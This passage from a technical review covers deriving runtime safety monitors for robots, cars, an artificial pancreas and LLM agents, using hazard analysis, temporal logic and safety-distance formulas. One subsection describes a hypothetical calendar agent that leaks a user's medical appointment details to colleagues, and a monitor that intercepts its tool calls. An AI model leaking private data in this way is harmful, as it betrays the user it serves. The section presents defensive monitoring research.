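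Their tactics for this problem include giving the agent access to the variable, which corresponds to adding a sensor. Other tactics split the goal into stages or cases, so that different agents can handle different parts, or replace a state the agent cannot monitor with events it can. For instance, a robot that cannot detect whether it is inside a building might instead detect each time it passes through the door.

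The most fully explained tactic is to introduce a stand-in variable together with an "accuracy goal", which requires the stand-in to match the real variable. In the London Ambulance Service example, the dispatching software cannot observe where an incident is, so it uses the location on an incident form, and the assistant who takes the call becomes responsible for the form's accuracy. The airport robot's stored map likewise stands in for the real boundaries of the prohibited zones, so somebody at the airport should be responsible for keeping it accurate.

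Letier and van Lamsweerde are stricter than monitor designers about strengthening. In another of their examples, a controller must switch on a mine pump when the water is high but cannot monitor the water level. It could satisfy the goal by running the pump all the time, but they reject this because an agent must be able to achieve a goal without being more restrictive than the goal requires. Monitor designers accept some excess restriction, such as braking for pallets, and check afterwards that the robot can still do its work.

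The 2002 catalogue only partly makes up for the lack of a defined method that Masson noted in 2019. Letier and van Lamsweerde report that it helped them build large sets of goals significantly faster, but that applying it takes "much creative thinking and domain knowledge" and that it does not help in choosing between alternatives. An engineer using it for the blocked runway would know to look for an observable stand-in, but would still have to come up with the idea of using communication.

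### Testing what a substitute loses

A derivation can be logically correct and still fail because an assumption is false. Letier and van Lamsweerde give the example of an autopilot that must enable reverse thrust when a plane is moving on the runway. The autopilot cannot observe this directly, so it relies on pulses from a wheel sensor, on the assumption that the sensor pulses when the wheels turn and the wheels turn when the plane moves. But on a wet runway a plane can aquaplane, moving without its wheels turning. According to van Lamsweerde, the assumption that a moving plane's wheels turn may have been behind a serious incident in which an Airbus A320 landed in the rain at Warsaw.

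To find such failures systematically, van Lamsweerde recommends negating the assumption and looking for circumstances that would make the negation true, until the causes are specific enough for experts to judge how likely and serious they are. For example, a car might release its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator and wants to drive off. The engineer would then ask what else could speed up the engine. Air conditioning does, so on a hot day the handbrake could release when nobody intended to drive. The designers could exclude that case from the formula or use a different signal, such as a button.

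For a monitor, it is worth testing a substitute in both directions, because the consequences differ. If the danger can occur without the signal, the monitor misses it. If the signal can occur without the danger, the monitor interferes unnecessarily. The substitutions in the two robots could fail as follows:

| Danger | Signal used instead | Danger without the signal | Signal without the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
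| A human is too close to the factory platform | The laser distance is too short | A person is lying below the beam | A pallet is in the way |
| The airport robot is in a prohibited zone | The calculated distance is below the limit | The stored boundary is too far away | The stored boundary is too close |
| People cannot clear the runway | The robot is moving without communication | The operator is absent | The radio cuts out briefly and no plane is due |
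| A person is at the sensor arm | The upper lidar detects something there | A hand is below the lidar's beam | The lidar registers heavy rain as an obstacle |

The third column matters most for safety. Its entries require another sensor, another invariant or an operating rule, unless someone explicitly accepts the risk. The fourth column shows how much work the robot may lose.

Engineers also need to record which formula depends on which assumption. Dobi and colleagues found that the link between a system's safety goals and its component requirements is often not formally recorded, which makes it hard to trace a component's misbehaviour to a hazard. The record is also useful when circumstances change. At the airport, an operating rule keeps vehicles off the runway while the robot is working, so Sterela calculated the robot's stopping threshold for pedestrians moving at about 5 km/h. If the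 airport later allowed service cars on the runway, the monitor would keep using the same formula and could brake too late for a car. A written link from the operating rule to the threshold would show whoever changes the rule that the threshold needs recalculating.

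## Deriving monitors from unsafe control actions with STPA

Analysts using HAZOP-UML find hazards by asking how a mission could depart from its plan. But accidents can also happen when a mission follows its plan, because the plan was unsafe or because two components that each work correctly interfere with each other. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is meant to cover these cases too. It treats an accident as a failure by the people and machines controlling a process to keep it within safe limits. Analysts therefore go through the commands in a system and ask when each would be dangerous. The answers suit a monitor placed between a controller and a machine, because it can read the commands and block them.

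### From losses to unsafe commands

Analysts first list the losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned cannot accept, such as an injury in a collision. Then they list the hazards that could lead to those losses and negate each one to get a system constraint, which is STPA's name for a safety objective. The *STPA Handbook*, by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, recommends no more than about seven to ten hazards, because gaps are harder to spot in a longer list.

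The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands that people and components give each other and the feedback they get back. In a car with automatic emergency braking, the driver is at the top, the braking and speed controllers are in the middle, and the brake pedal and throttle are at the bottom. Each controller has a process model, its internal record of the thing it controls. The braking controller's process model would include the distance to the car ahead.

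In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways. The examples are for the emergency brake that Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) analysed in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the braking command |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | It does not brake when an object is approaching and it detects an imminent collision |
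| The controller gives it | It brakes when the object is at a safe distance |
| The timing or order is wrong | It brakes late, when the car is already too close |
| The duration is wrong | It brakes too briefly to prevent an imminent collision |

The handbook describes these four categories as provably complete, but analysts may not consider every relevant circumstance within each one. Gautham and colleagues point out that braking at a given moment may normally prevent a collision but come too late on a snowy road. An analyst who never thinks of snow can work through all four categories and still miss this case.

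A command's context is the set of circumstances that make it unsafe. The handbook requires the context to describe the actual state of the world, not what the controller believes. For example, "the controller brakes during a normal takeoff" is correct, but "the controller brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is not, because it includes a cause. The first row of the table breaks this rule because it applies only when the controller detects an imminent collision. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the controller won't detect the imminent collision, and a monitor based on that wording would report nothing.

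The fourth step identifies loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might have no effect. The controller may have failed, its algorithm may be flawed, another controller may have sent it an unsafe command, or its process model may be wrong. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft's wheel speed momentarily reads zero while the anti-skid system is working. The brake controller's process model then wrongly shows the aircraft as stopped, so the controller does not brake. Analysts have had less structure for this step than for the third. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a formal pattern for scenarios, partly because newcomers get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

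### Writing an unsafe control action as a formula

Thomas and Leveson (2012), in *Generating Formal Model-Based Safety Requirements for Complex, Software- and Human-Intensive Systems*, gave STPA a mathematical structure. An unsafe control action consists of a controller, a command, a context, and whether the controller gives the command or withholds it. The context is a set of variables with a value for each. For the doors of a train, the variables could be whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency and whether the train is at a platform. Software can list every combination, and engineers then judge which ones are hazardous:

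| Train | Emergency | Position | Is it hazardous to open the doors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Yes or no | Anywhere | Yes |
| Stopped | Yes | Anywhere | No, but opening them late is |
| Stopped | No | Away from a platform | Yes |
| Stopped | No | At a platform | No |

The first row translates directly into temporal logic:

□ ( train moving → ¬ open doors )

A second table lists the contexts where it is hazardous *not* to open the doors. If the same context is hazardous in both tables, the requirements conflict. For example, if a moving train is on fire, opening the doors could injure passengers, but keeping the doors closed could trap passengers in the fire. A monitor cannot resolve this conflict by blocking or forcing the command. The designers would have to change the train, perhaps by giving passengers a way into the next carriage.

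Timing is harder to translate into formulas. In *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024) wrote formulas for six types of unsafe control action, treating "too early", "too late", "too long" and "too short" as separate types. They used linear temporal logic, which resembles STL but counts steps instead of measuring time. The types have no official interpretation, and they disagree with several of others' formulas. For instance, an earlier formula for "too late" rejected even a run in which the controller sent the command from the first step onward.

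"Not provided" is ambiguous too. Suppose a car must brake whenever it is within a certain range of the car ahead. This could mean that the controller must brake at every step while the car is in that range, or at least once before the car leaves it. Petzold and von Hanxleden chose the second reading to keep "not provided" distinct from "too late" and "stopped too soon".

For a monitor, the second reading is a poor choice. The monitor could not report a violation until the car had left the range, and one way to leave it is to get even closer. Their formula for "too late" works better:

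□ ( ¬ close → next ( close → brake ) )

It means that if the car is not close now but is close at the next step, the controller must be braking at that step. A monitor can check this as soon as the car gets close. Combined with the formula for "stopped too soon", it requires the controller to brake for as long as the car stays close, which is the same requirement as in the first reading.

In *Safe Behavior Model Synthesis* (2025), the same researchers generated a cruise controller from such formulas and ran it on a Lego robot that followed another. The controller worked as intended, but they had to add the sensor readings and the safe distance calculation by hand. STPA describes the distance only as "close", without giving a threshold in metres.

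### Monitors for an emergency brake

Gautham and colleagues carried the derivation through to working monitors for a simulated car. The car combines radar and camera data to estimate the distance and relative speed of the "most important object", which may be the car ahead or a pedestrian who steps out. As the object gets closer, the braking controller warns the driver, then brakes partially in two stages, and finally brakes fully. It also sends the speed controller a status number, 0 when it is not braking and 1, 2 or 3 for the three levels of braking. The speed controller should release the throttle whenever the status is not 0.

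One of their derivations runs as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss | Death or injury in a collision |
| Hazard | Unsafe distance to the most important object |
| System constraint | The car must always keep a safe distance from that object |
| Unsafe control action | The braking controller brakes but sends the wrong status |
| Loss scenario | The speed controller keeps the throttle on while the car brakes |
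| Component constraint | When the braking controller starts to brake, it must update the status |
| Monitored property | If deceleration exceeds a set limit, the status is not 0 |

The brakes and the throttle could work against each other for two more reasons. The speed controller's algorithm may be wrong, so a second property requires the controller to release the throttle whenever the status is 1, 2 or 3. The status may also arrive late, so a third property limits the time between successive packets on the CAN bus, the network that connects the car's controllers.

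The cause also determines the kind of monitor. A data monitor checks the values sent from sensors, to actuators or between controllers. A network monitor checks the messages themselves, including their timing and format. A functional monitor checks whether a controller's behaviour is right for its inputs and internal state. Here, a network monitor checks the packet property, and two functional monitors, one at each controller, check the other two properties.

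The researchers then injected two faults. In the first, they corrupted the status number, so the car braked while the speed controller continued to apply the throttle. After 4 seconds, the distance to the object had fallen to 1.9 metres, below the 2.4-metre minimum. The functional monitor at the braking controller detected the fault well before that. The other two monitors did not detect it because the speed controller was responding correctly to the status it received and the packets were arriving on time.

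In the second run, the researchers simulated an attacker who sent extra messages on the CAN bus, which delayed the distance and speed data sent to the braking controller. The network monitor detected the delay first. Later, a functional monitor at the braking controller also raised an alarm, because the car was not slowing down even though the time to collision was shorter than the time needed to stop.

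A simulation of this size can show that a fault may be undetectable from one place and obvious from another, since one example is enough for that. It cannot show how often the monitors would catch faults or raise false alarms in real traffic. Both faults came from scenarios that the analysts had already written properties for, so the test provides little evidence about faults they had not thought of. The car still got too close because the monitors only raised alarms, and nothing in the simulation released the throttle in response.

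The successful property is sound if "deceleration" means the braking controller's own output. A monitor that measured the car's actual deceleration could raise a false alarm when the driver braked hard, because the emergency brake's status would correctly be 0.

### Learned thresholds for an artificial pancreas

Someone has to set the limits in the emergency-brake properties. Engineers can calculate some limits from physics, but limits that depend on how a particular person's body responds to insulin are harder to calculate. In *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues took the form of their rules from hazard analysis and learned the limits from simulated accidents.

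An artificial pancreas treats type 1 diabetes. A sensor measures the patient's blood glucose, a controller calculates a dose and a pump delivers the insulin. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause seizures or death, while too little lets it rise and damage tissue. The controller has four commands: increase the insulin rate, decrease it, keep it unchanged or stop delivery.

The monitor's observations are the glucose level, the amount of insulin still active in the body (called insulin on board) and how fast each is changing. It cannot measure insulin on board, so it calculates it from past doses. The researchers combined ranges of these variables with the four commands and picked out the dangerous combinations, much as an engineer would for the train doors. This gave twelve rules in STL. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas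 Systems* (2021), the group's earlier paper on the monitor, the first rule reads, in words:

□ ( glucose above target and rising ∧ insulin on board falling and below β₁ → ¬ decrease insulin )

A doctor could check this rule without knowing β₁. To find β₁, the researchers injected faults into the controller's software, for example by freezing a reading or setting it to its maximum, and recorded which runs became hazardous. They then chose thresholds that covered the hazardous runs as tightly as possible. Suppose cutting the dose led to hazards when 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 units of insulin were on board. Then β₁ would have to be above 0.9 to cover all three runs, but only slightly above, so that the monitor doesn't also flag harmless cuts.

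An ordinary error measure, such as squared difference, penalises a threshold just below 0.9 no more than one just above it, although the lower threshold would miss a hazard. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a measure that grows exponentially when the threshold is on the wrong side and about linearly when it is on the right side.

They tested the monitor with two controllers and two patient simulators, Glucosym and UVA-Padova, using ten simulated patients in each simulator. Every patient went through 882 faults, and each run covered about twelve hours without meals. Without a monitor, 33.9% of the runs in Glucosym and 39.3% in UVA-Padova became hazardous. The F1 score in the table ranges from 0 to 1, and either missed hazards or false alarms lower it.

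| Monitor | Missed hazards, Glucosym | False alarms, Glucosym | F1, Glucosym | F1, UVA-Padova |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | 32% | 2% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Glucose prediction from a physiological model | 34% | 2% | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Neural network (LSTM) | 6% | 4% | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Rules without learned thresholds | 30% | 1% | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Rules with learned thresholds | 2% | 1% | 0.96 | 0.97 |

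Learning the thresholds accounted for most of the rules' advantage in Glucosym, where the same rules without learned thresholds missed nearly a third of the hazards. In UVA-Padova, the physiological model did almost as well as the learned rules. Unlike the neural network, the rules can be read by people, and checking them took about 16 microseconds per step, compared with 18 milliseconds for the network. The monitor gave about 100 minutes' warning on average.

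The monitor's performance depends heavily on the data used to learn its thresholds. With thresholds learned only from fault-free runs, it missed 27% of hazards. When the thresholds were learned from some patients and tested on others, it missed 8% and raised false alarms 8% of the time. It missed almost none with thresholds learned from a patient's own faulty runs, but engineers cannot inject faults into a real patient's insulin pump to collect such data, so they would first need an accurate simulation of that patient.

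Zhou and colleagues also ran the method on past records from a clinical trial with 168 patients, so the monitor did not affect anyone's treatment. The F1 score fell to 0.86, although the monitors predicted 99.5% of the episodes of very high or very low glucose. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at one reading every five minutes. The researchers assume that a false alarm only bothers the patient, who checks the command before acting.

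A monitor that acts by itself also has to choose a safe reaction. In the 2021 paper, the monitor stopped the insulin if there was too much and gave a fixed maximum dose if there was too little. This crude reaction had a 54% success rate in preventing hazards, far below the monitor's success in predicting them.

### Where to place the monitors

Zhou and colleagues recommend placing a monitor as close to the actuators as possible, such as inside the insulin pump. A monitor there can check the final command regardless of what caused it, and an attacker has fewer ways to bypass the monitor. Gautham and colleagues instead spread their monitors through the system, near the places where faults begin.

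How quickly a fault becomes dangerous affects this choice. In the pancreas simulations, a hazard followed about three hours after the fault on average, so the monitor had time to wait for a bad command. When Zhou and colleagues applied their method to OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, the average was 6.4 seconds. A monitor further upstream could leave more of that time to respond.

A monitor near the actuators might also have detected the corrupted status in the emergency-brake simulation. If it read both the brake and throttle commands, it could enforce the rule that they must never be on together. It would not identify the faulty controller, but it could release the throttle without that information. A monitor inside the braking controller can identify the fault, but it is less independent of the software it checks.

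With either position, the sensors still need to be checked, which Zhou and colleagues leave to some other method. A data monitor near the sensor could do part of this checking.

### Constraints on an AI agent's tool calls

The same derivation works for software agents, whose commands are calls to tools such as email or a calendar. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room and tells the user's colleagues why. The loss is a leak of private information. The researchers derive from it the requirement that emails contain only essential details, and then a specification that every call to the email tool must exclude data that should be kept private from the recipient. Another specification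 requires the agent to follow every calendar update directly with one email to each attendee. Separate software would intercept each call before it runs and block it, allow it or ask the user. So far the design has been tested only as a formal model, in which an automatic search of short runs found leaks without the rules and none with them.

Tool calls are much easier to observe than a street. A call arrives as text with the name of the tool and its arguments, so the monitor can read that the agent is about to send an email instead of inferring it from pixels. It can also keep an exact log to check rules about the order of calls. But the log has to be complete. When Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their own hazard analysis tool, one hazard they found was a call to the language model that the software never logs.

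The meaning of the data is still hard to observe. The monitor can read an appointment's title, but it needs a label to identify the title as private, and the label has to stay attached when the agent rephrases the title. Doshi and colleagues want tools to supply these labels, including an "unsure" value that makes the monitor prompt the user.

*SafeOrchestrate* (2026) applies a similar check to tool calls that control physical equipment, without using STPA. It can compare a call with the whole specification, not only with the rule that triggered the call, so it can block an action that one rule permits and another forbids.

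### Choosing between HAZOP-UML and STPA

Petzold and von Hanxleden repeat the common claim that STPA identifies more risks than traditional methods, but they cite Leveson, who helped develop STPA. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022) compares the four methods on an automatic emergency brake and discusses combining them. It uses a framework for how readily people adopt a technology, so it does not directly test which method leads to better monitors.

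Both methods can find many of the same problems by different routes. In HAZOP-UML, the analysts found the wrong map at the airport as soon as they applied "other than" to the operator's first message. In STPA, it would probably come up in the fourth step, as a reason why the robot's process model was wrong. STPA is better at revealing conflicts between controllers, like the brake and the throttle, which a diagram of the operator and the robot would not show. But according to the handbook, a control structure does not usually capture physical proximity, so an analyst who drew only the airport robot's commands could easily overlook that its light sensor passes just above the lamps.

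HAZOP-UML produces a sentence describing a dangerous situation, and the engineer writing the monitor has to find signals for it and write an invariant. STPA produces a command and a context, which are already structured like a formula, but the engineer still has to find signals for the context.

However, a rule about commands can't detect when a correct command is carried out badly. If the controller orders the car to brake in time but the brakes are worn, the controller has followed the rule, but the car will still get too close. STPA includes such cases among its loss scenarios, but a monitor needs an invariant on the distance itself to detect them. A system with several controllers could therefore use command rules from STPA along with a few invariants on its physical state. For a single robot with a brake and a laser, the invariants may be enough, and HAZOP-UML is a more direct way to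 get them.

Neither method supplies numerical limits. For example, the handbook's constraint for an aircraft's automatic brakes requires them to engage within "TBD seconds" of touchdown, and someone has to replace "TBD" with a number before a monitor can check the constraint.

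## Calculating thresholds and safety margins

The safety margin between the monitor's threshold and the limit has to leave the robot enough room to stop. When a mobile robot drives towards a person, four things use up the distance between them. The robot travels at full speed until its brakes engage, and then travels further while braking. The person may be walking towards it the whole time. The sensor may also have overestimated the distance to begin with. Adding these up gives the threshold:

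threshold = v·T + v²/2a + u·(T + v/a) + e

Here v is the robot's speed, T is the delay before the brakes engage, a is the deceleration, u is the person's speed and e is the largest sensor error. Braking to a standstill takes v/a seconds, so the person walks for T + v/a seconds before the robot stops. The limit in this case is contact, a distance of zero.

### A worked example

For the airport robot, Masson gives a top speed of 1.4 m/s and a pedestrian speed of about 5 km/h (1.39 m/s), but not the threshold that Sterela calculated. The calculation below is therefore only an illustration. It assumes a deceleration of 1 m/s², a delay of 0.3 seconds and a sensor error of 0.1 metres.

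| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's travel before braking | 1.4 × 0.3 | 0.42 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 1.4² ÷ (2 × 1) | 0.98 m |
| Time until the robot stops | 0.3 + 1.4 ÷ 1 | 1.7 s |
| Person's travel in that time | 1.39 × 1.7 | 2.36 m |
| Sensor error | | 0.10 m |
| Threshold | 0.42 + 0.98 + 2.36 + 0.10 | 3.86 m |

The monitor has to brake when anyone comes within about 3.9 metres. The robot travels only 1.40 metres of that, and the person travels most of the rest. For a wall, a threshold of 1.5 metres would be enough.

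To see which assumption matters most, an engineer can make each value twice as bad while leaving the others alone:

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 3.9 m |
| Sensor error of 0.2 m | 4.0 m |
| Delay of 0.6 s | 4.7 m |
| Person moving at 10 km/h | 6.2 m |
| Deceleration of 0.5 m/s² | 6.8 m |
| Robot moving at 2.8 m/s | 9.2 m |

Weak brakes increase the threshold in two ways, because the robot travels further before it stops and the person has more time to walk towards it. A wet runway could therefore increase it much more than an imprecise laser would. Speed has the largest effect and is also the easiest value for the robot to change while working. At 0.7 m/s, the threshold falls to 1.9 metres.

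### Reading the sensor often enough

SMOF models divide the distance to a prohibited zone into three ranges: outside the margin, within the margin and inside the zone. A robot moving within the margin is in a warning state, meaning it could reach a catastrophic state in one step. In the model, the distance can change by only one range per step, so the robot cannot enter the zone without passing through a warning state.

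On the real robot, this is true only if the signal cannot cross the whole margin between two readings:

fastest change in the signal × time between readings < margin

With the values above, the margin around a prohibited zone is 1.5 metres, which the robot can cross in just over a second. If the monitor read the distance every two seconds, the robot could be outside the margin at one reading and inside the zone at the next.

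Meeting this condition does not guarantee that the robot stops in time. Suppose the monitor takes a reading every 0.5 seconds and the 0.3-second delay covers only processing and the brakes. The robot could be just outside the margin at one reading and 0.7 metres into it at the next. It would then need 1.4 metres to stop but have only 0.8 metres left. Masson's model deals with this by treating the stop as effective only if the robot has just crossed the threshold. That is realistic only if the engineer includes the full time between readings in T, which raises T to 0.8 seconds and the margin to 2.2 metres.

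Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods...*, measured this effect with a camera-based system that slows a robot arm when someone comes near. They flashed a light bulb and timed how long the arm took to slow down. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera took an image, because the system then had to repeat most of its processing.

The signal can jump at any sampling rate if a person steps out from behind a parked vehicle two metres away, or if a camera does not recognise them until they are that close. The example robot could stop in time at 0.7 m/s but not at full speed, so it would have to slow down wherever people might be hidden.

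### The separation distance for collaborative robots

Factories have a standard version of this calculation. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 defines a protective separation distance, the shortest distance allowed between a person and any hazardous moving part of a robot:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first three terms are the person's movement, the robot's movement before it reacts, and the robot's stopping distance. Z_d and Z_r are the errors in locating the person and the robot. C is the intrusion distance, or how far part of a body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. For a flat light curtain, Bricher and Müller give the rule C = 8(d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. If d is 30, C is 128 millimetres.

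The worked example uses the same formula but omits C and Z_r. If the person's speed isn't measured, the specification assumes 1.6 m/s, which would raise the example's threshold to 4.2 metres. Bricher and Müller use 2.0 m/s for distances under half a metre.

The specification's content is now part of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has a mandatory annex on the separation distance. It covers workplaces with adult workers where public access is restricted or excluded, so its values may not suit a robot in a shopping centre, where children may run.

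The calculated distance is only as reliable as its input values. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres for a UR10e robot arm, before adding C and Z_d. It uses a speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 0.05 metres. But an arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds travels 0.25 metres, so these values cannot all describe the same stop. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes people move at only 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. With the paper's other values, this lower speed makes the distance about 18 centimetres shorter than the default speed would.

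Bricher and Müller measured how much delay four neural networks for locating a worker beside the arm would add to the safety margin. The fastest took up to 305 milliseconds, during which a person could walk 0.49 metres. The most accurate took up to 812 milliseconds, during which a person could walk 1.30 metres, and reduced the depth error only from 21 to 15 centimetres. With either network, the arm still finished its screwing task in about 22.8 seconds, compared with 27.0 seconds with a laser scanner. The test involved one person and one task.

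Their error figures also understate the worst case. They add the standard deviation to the average error, and if the errors are normally distributed, about one in six would exceed that sum. A bigger Z_d also doesn't help when the network fails to detect the person at all, which happened in some poses.

### The safe distance for cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of formal driving rules from the car technology company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define the minimum distance to a car ahead that is driving in the same direction. In slightly simplified notation:

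d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max

The rear car drives at v_r and the front car at v_f. During its response time ρ, the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_max. If the calculated distance is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

The response time has to allow for the rear car accelerating as hard as it can before it starts braking, which is the worst case according to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022).

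For example, suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car needs 65.4 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the safe distance is 40.4 metres.

| Part of the calculation | Robot separation distance | RSS safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| Own movement before braking | Speed × reaction time | The same, plus possible acceleration |
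| Own braking | Stopping distance | Stopping distance from the higher speed |
| Other party's movement | Added | Subtracted |
| Measurement errors | Three separate terms | None; a separate sensing model handles them |
| Assumed behaviour of the other party | Walks straight towards the robot at a fixed speed until it stops | Brakes no harder than b_max and does not reverse |

The formulas differ most in how much they rely on the other party. The robot formula assumes no help from the person. RSS assumes that the front car keeps moving for a while as it brakes, which shortens the required distance. RSS's separate formula for two cars driving towards each other assumes that both drivers brake.

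Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following these rules never hits the car in front if the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the model with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. But one of the assumptions is how hard the front car can brake, which the rear car cannot measure. If the front car in the example braked at 10 m/s², its stopping distance would be 5 metres shorter, and the rear car could hit it.

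A larger b_max would cover more cases but require longer gaps. If it were infinite, a car would have to treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally under such a rule, and they want regulators to choose the values. They aim for the car never to *cause* an accident, which is weaker than the objective of never colliding.

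### The cost of worst-case values

A worst-case threshold combines the fastest person, the slowest reaction and the weakest braking. These rarely occur together, so a robot using such a threshold often stops when nobody is in danger. The example robot would stop for someone 3.5 metres away even if they were walking away.

One way to reduce these stops is to let the robot slow down as people approach. Solving the earlier formula for speed gives the fastest safe speed at a measured distance d:

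v_max = √(u² + a²T² + 2a(d − e)) − aT − u

At 2 metres, the example robot could drive at about 0.72 m/s, and it would have to be stationary at about half a metre. The rule is still worst-case because it keeps the same assumptions about the person and the brakes.

However, slowing down may not save much time if the rule assumes that everyone is walking towards the robot. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a robot arm moving objects near a person for 15,000 seconds. When the rule assumed the person was always approaching at 1.6 m/s, the arm averaged 15% of its normal speed and completed 41 laps of its task. Their controller instead uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict how close the arm and the person will get while the arm stops. With this controller, the arm averaged 81%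 of its normal speed and completed 789 laps.

Some of this improvement probably came from steering, because the new controller could move the arm around the person while the older rule kept it on a fixed path. The controller assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the arm brakes. In a test with a real arm, people sometimes moved towards it too suddenly, and the arm briefly kept moving towards them after they were closer than the minimum distance. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger fixed buffer, which would reduce the time saved.

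Another approach keeps the worst-case speed but applies it to each part of the body. Software calculates everywhere a person's hands, arms and head could be by the time the robot stops, and checks whether the robot's path crosses any of those places. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), a robot can then keep working with someone only about 0.2 metres away, as long as it measures their pose continuously.

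### Probabilistic margins

A probabilistic margin covers the movements a person is likely to make rather than every movement the assumptions allow. *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2025), for example, adjusts a robot's behaviour to the uncertainty in its predictions of human motion. This made safety violations rarer and smaller but did not eliminate them.

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate how much risk such a margin leaves. Their system uses two cameras to predict where 13 of a person's joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds, and draws a sphere around each predicted position. They sized the spheres using conformal prediction. They ran the predictor on recordings it had not trained on, compared its errors with its uncertainty estimates, and scaled the spheres so that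 each would contain the true position 99.99% of the time.

They compared this with a worst-case model in which every body part can move at 2 m/s in any direction. They also tried a stricter calibration that requires all the spheres in a prediction to be right at once.

| Margin | Median volume | Joint positions outside the margin | Upper bound on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case speed | 0.686 m³ | 5 per million | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
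| Calibrated for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 160 per million | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Calibrated for the whole prediction | 0.413 m³ | 1 per million | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The first calibration made the typical margin 7.6 times smaller, but joints fell outside it about 32 times as often. The stricter calibration beat the worst-case model on all three measures, but it produces very large margins when the predictor's uncertainty is high. The largest 5% were over 6.3 cubic metres, compared with 3.2 for the worst-case model, so a robot using it might still stop often in difficult situations.

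With a worst-case margin, the robot cannot hit anyone while it is moving, as long as every assumption holds. A probabilistic margin only limits how often failures happen, and that limit is valid only if people behave as they did in the calibration recordings. Even in this test, the first calibration missed 160 positions per million against a target of 100, possibly because Thumm and colleagues had calibrated it on one person and tested it on another.

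The limit also depends on how the robot is used. Collaborative robots commonly have to keep their rate of dangerous failures below 10⁻⁶ per hour. The first calibration barely meets this requirement in a simulation where someone is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. If people spent twice as long there, the bound would probably exceed the requirement. Certification also requires safeguards against hardware and software faults, and the system has no backup hardware.

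Worst-case assumptions can also be wrong. Thumm and colleagues removed every recording in which part of the body moved faster than 2 m/s before comparing the margins, so the results do not show how any of the margins would perform when someone suddenly throws out an arm.

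## Choosing the monitor's reactions and checking the rules

A threshold determines when the monitor acts, but someone must also choose what it does. For a robot that is going too fast, braking is the obvious choice. When a hazard involves several variables, it is harder to tell whether a reaction blocks every route to the hazard and whether it also stops the robot from doing its job. In *SMOF*, Machin, Guiochet and colleagues (2018) automate the search for suitable reactions. The engineer models the hazard as a small set of states and lists the interventions available to the monitor. A program then looks for combinations that are safe and still let the robot work.

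The program relies on the model checker NuSMV. Engineers could write the rules by hand and check them in NuSMV, but LAAS-CNRS describes this as tedious and error-prone.

### A speed limit in three states

Masson explains the method using the airport robot's speed limit. The robot's speed v can take any value, but the monitor only needs to distinguish three ranges:

| v in the model | Real speed | Type of state |
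|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below the margin | Safe |
| 1 | Within the margin | Warning |
| 2 | At or above the maximum | Catastrophic |

The engineer marks state 2 as catastrophic. At each step, the speed can stay in the same range or move to an adjacent one, so the robot can enter state 2 only from state 1. SMOF treats catastrophic states as irreversible, so no transition leads out of state 2. The software then identifies state 1 as the only warning state.

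Next, the engineer describes each intervention by its effect and its preconditions. The effect removes some transitions, and the preconditions are the circumstances in which this works. The effect of braking is that the speed does not rise into the next range:

next(v) ≠ v + 1

Its precondition is that v was 0 one step before the monitor applied the brakes, because the margin is large enough only if the robot has just entered it. Preconditions can also apply to the current state. For example, a lock that keeps an arm from extending works only if the arm is still folded.

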